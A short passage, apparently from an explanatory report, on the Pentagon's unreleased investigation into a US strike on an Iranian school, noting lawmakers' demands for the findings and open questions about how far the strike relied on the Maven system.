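Publishing the findings would at least let people contest the official account afterwards. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Until it releases them, the public has to rely largely on what officials have told reporters, and can't check how much time anyone spent on the target or how far they relied on Maven.
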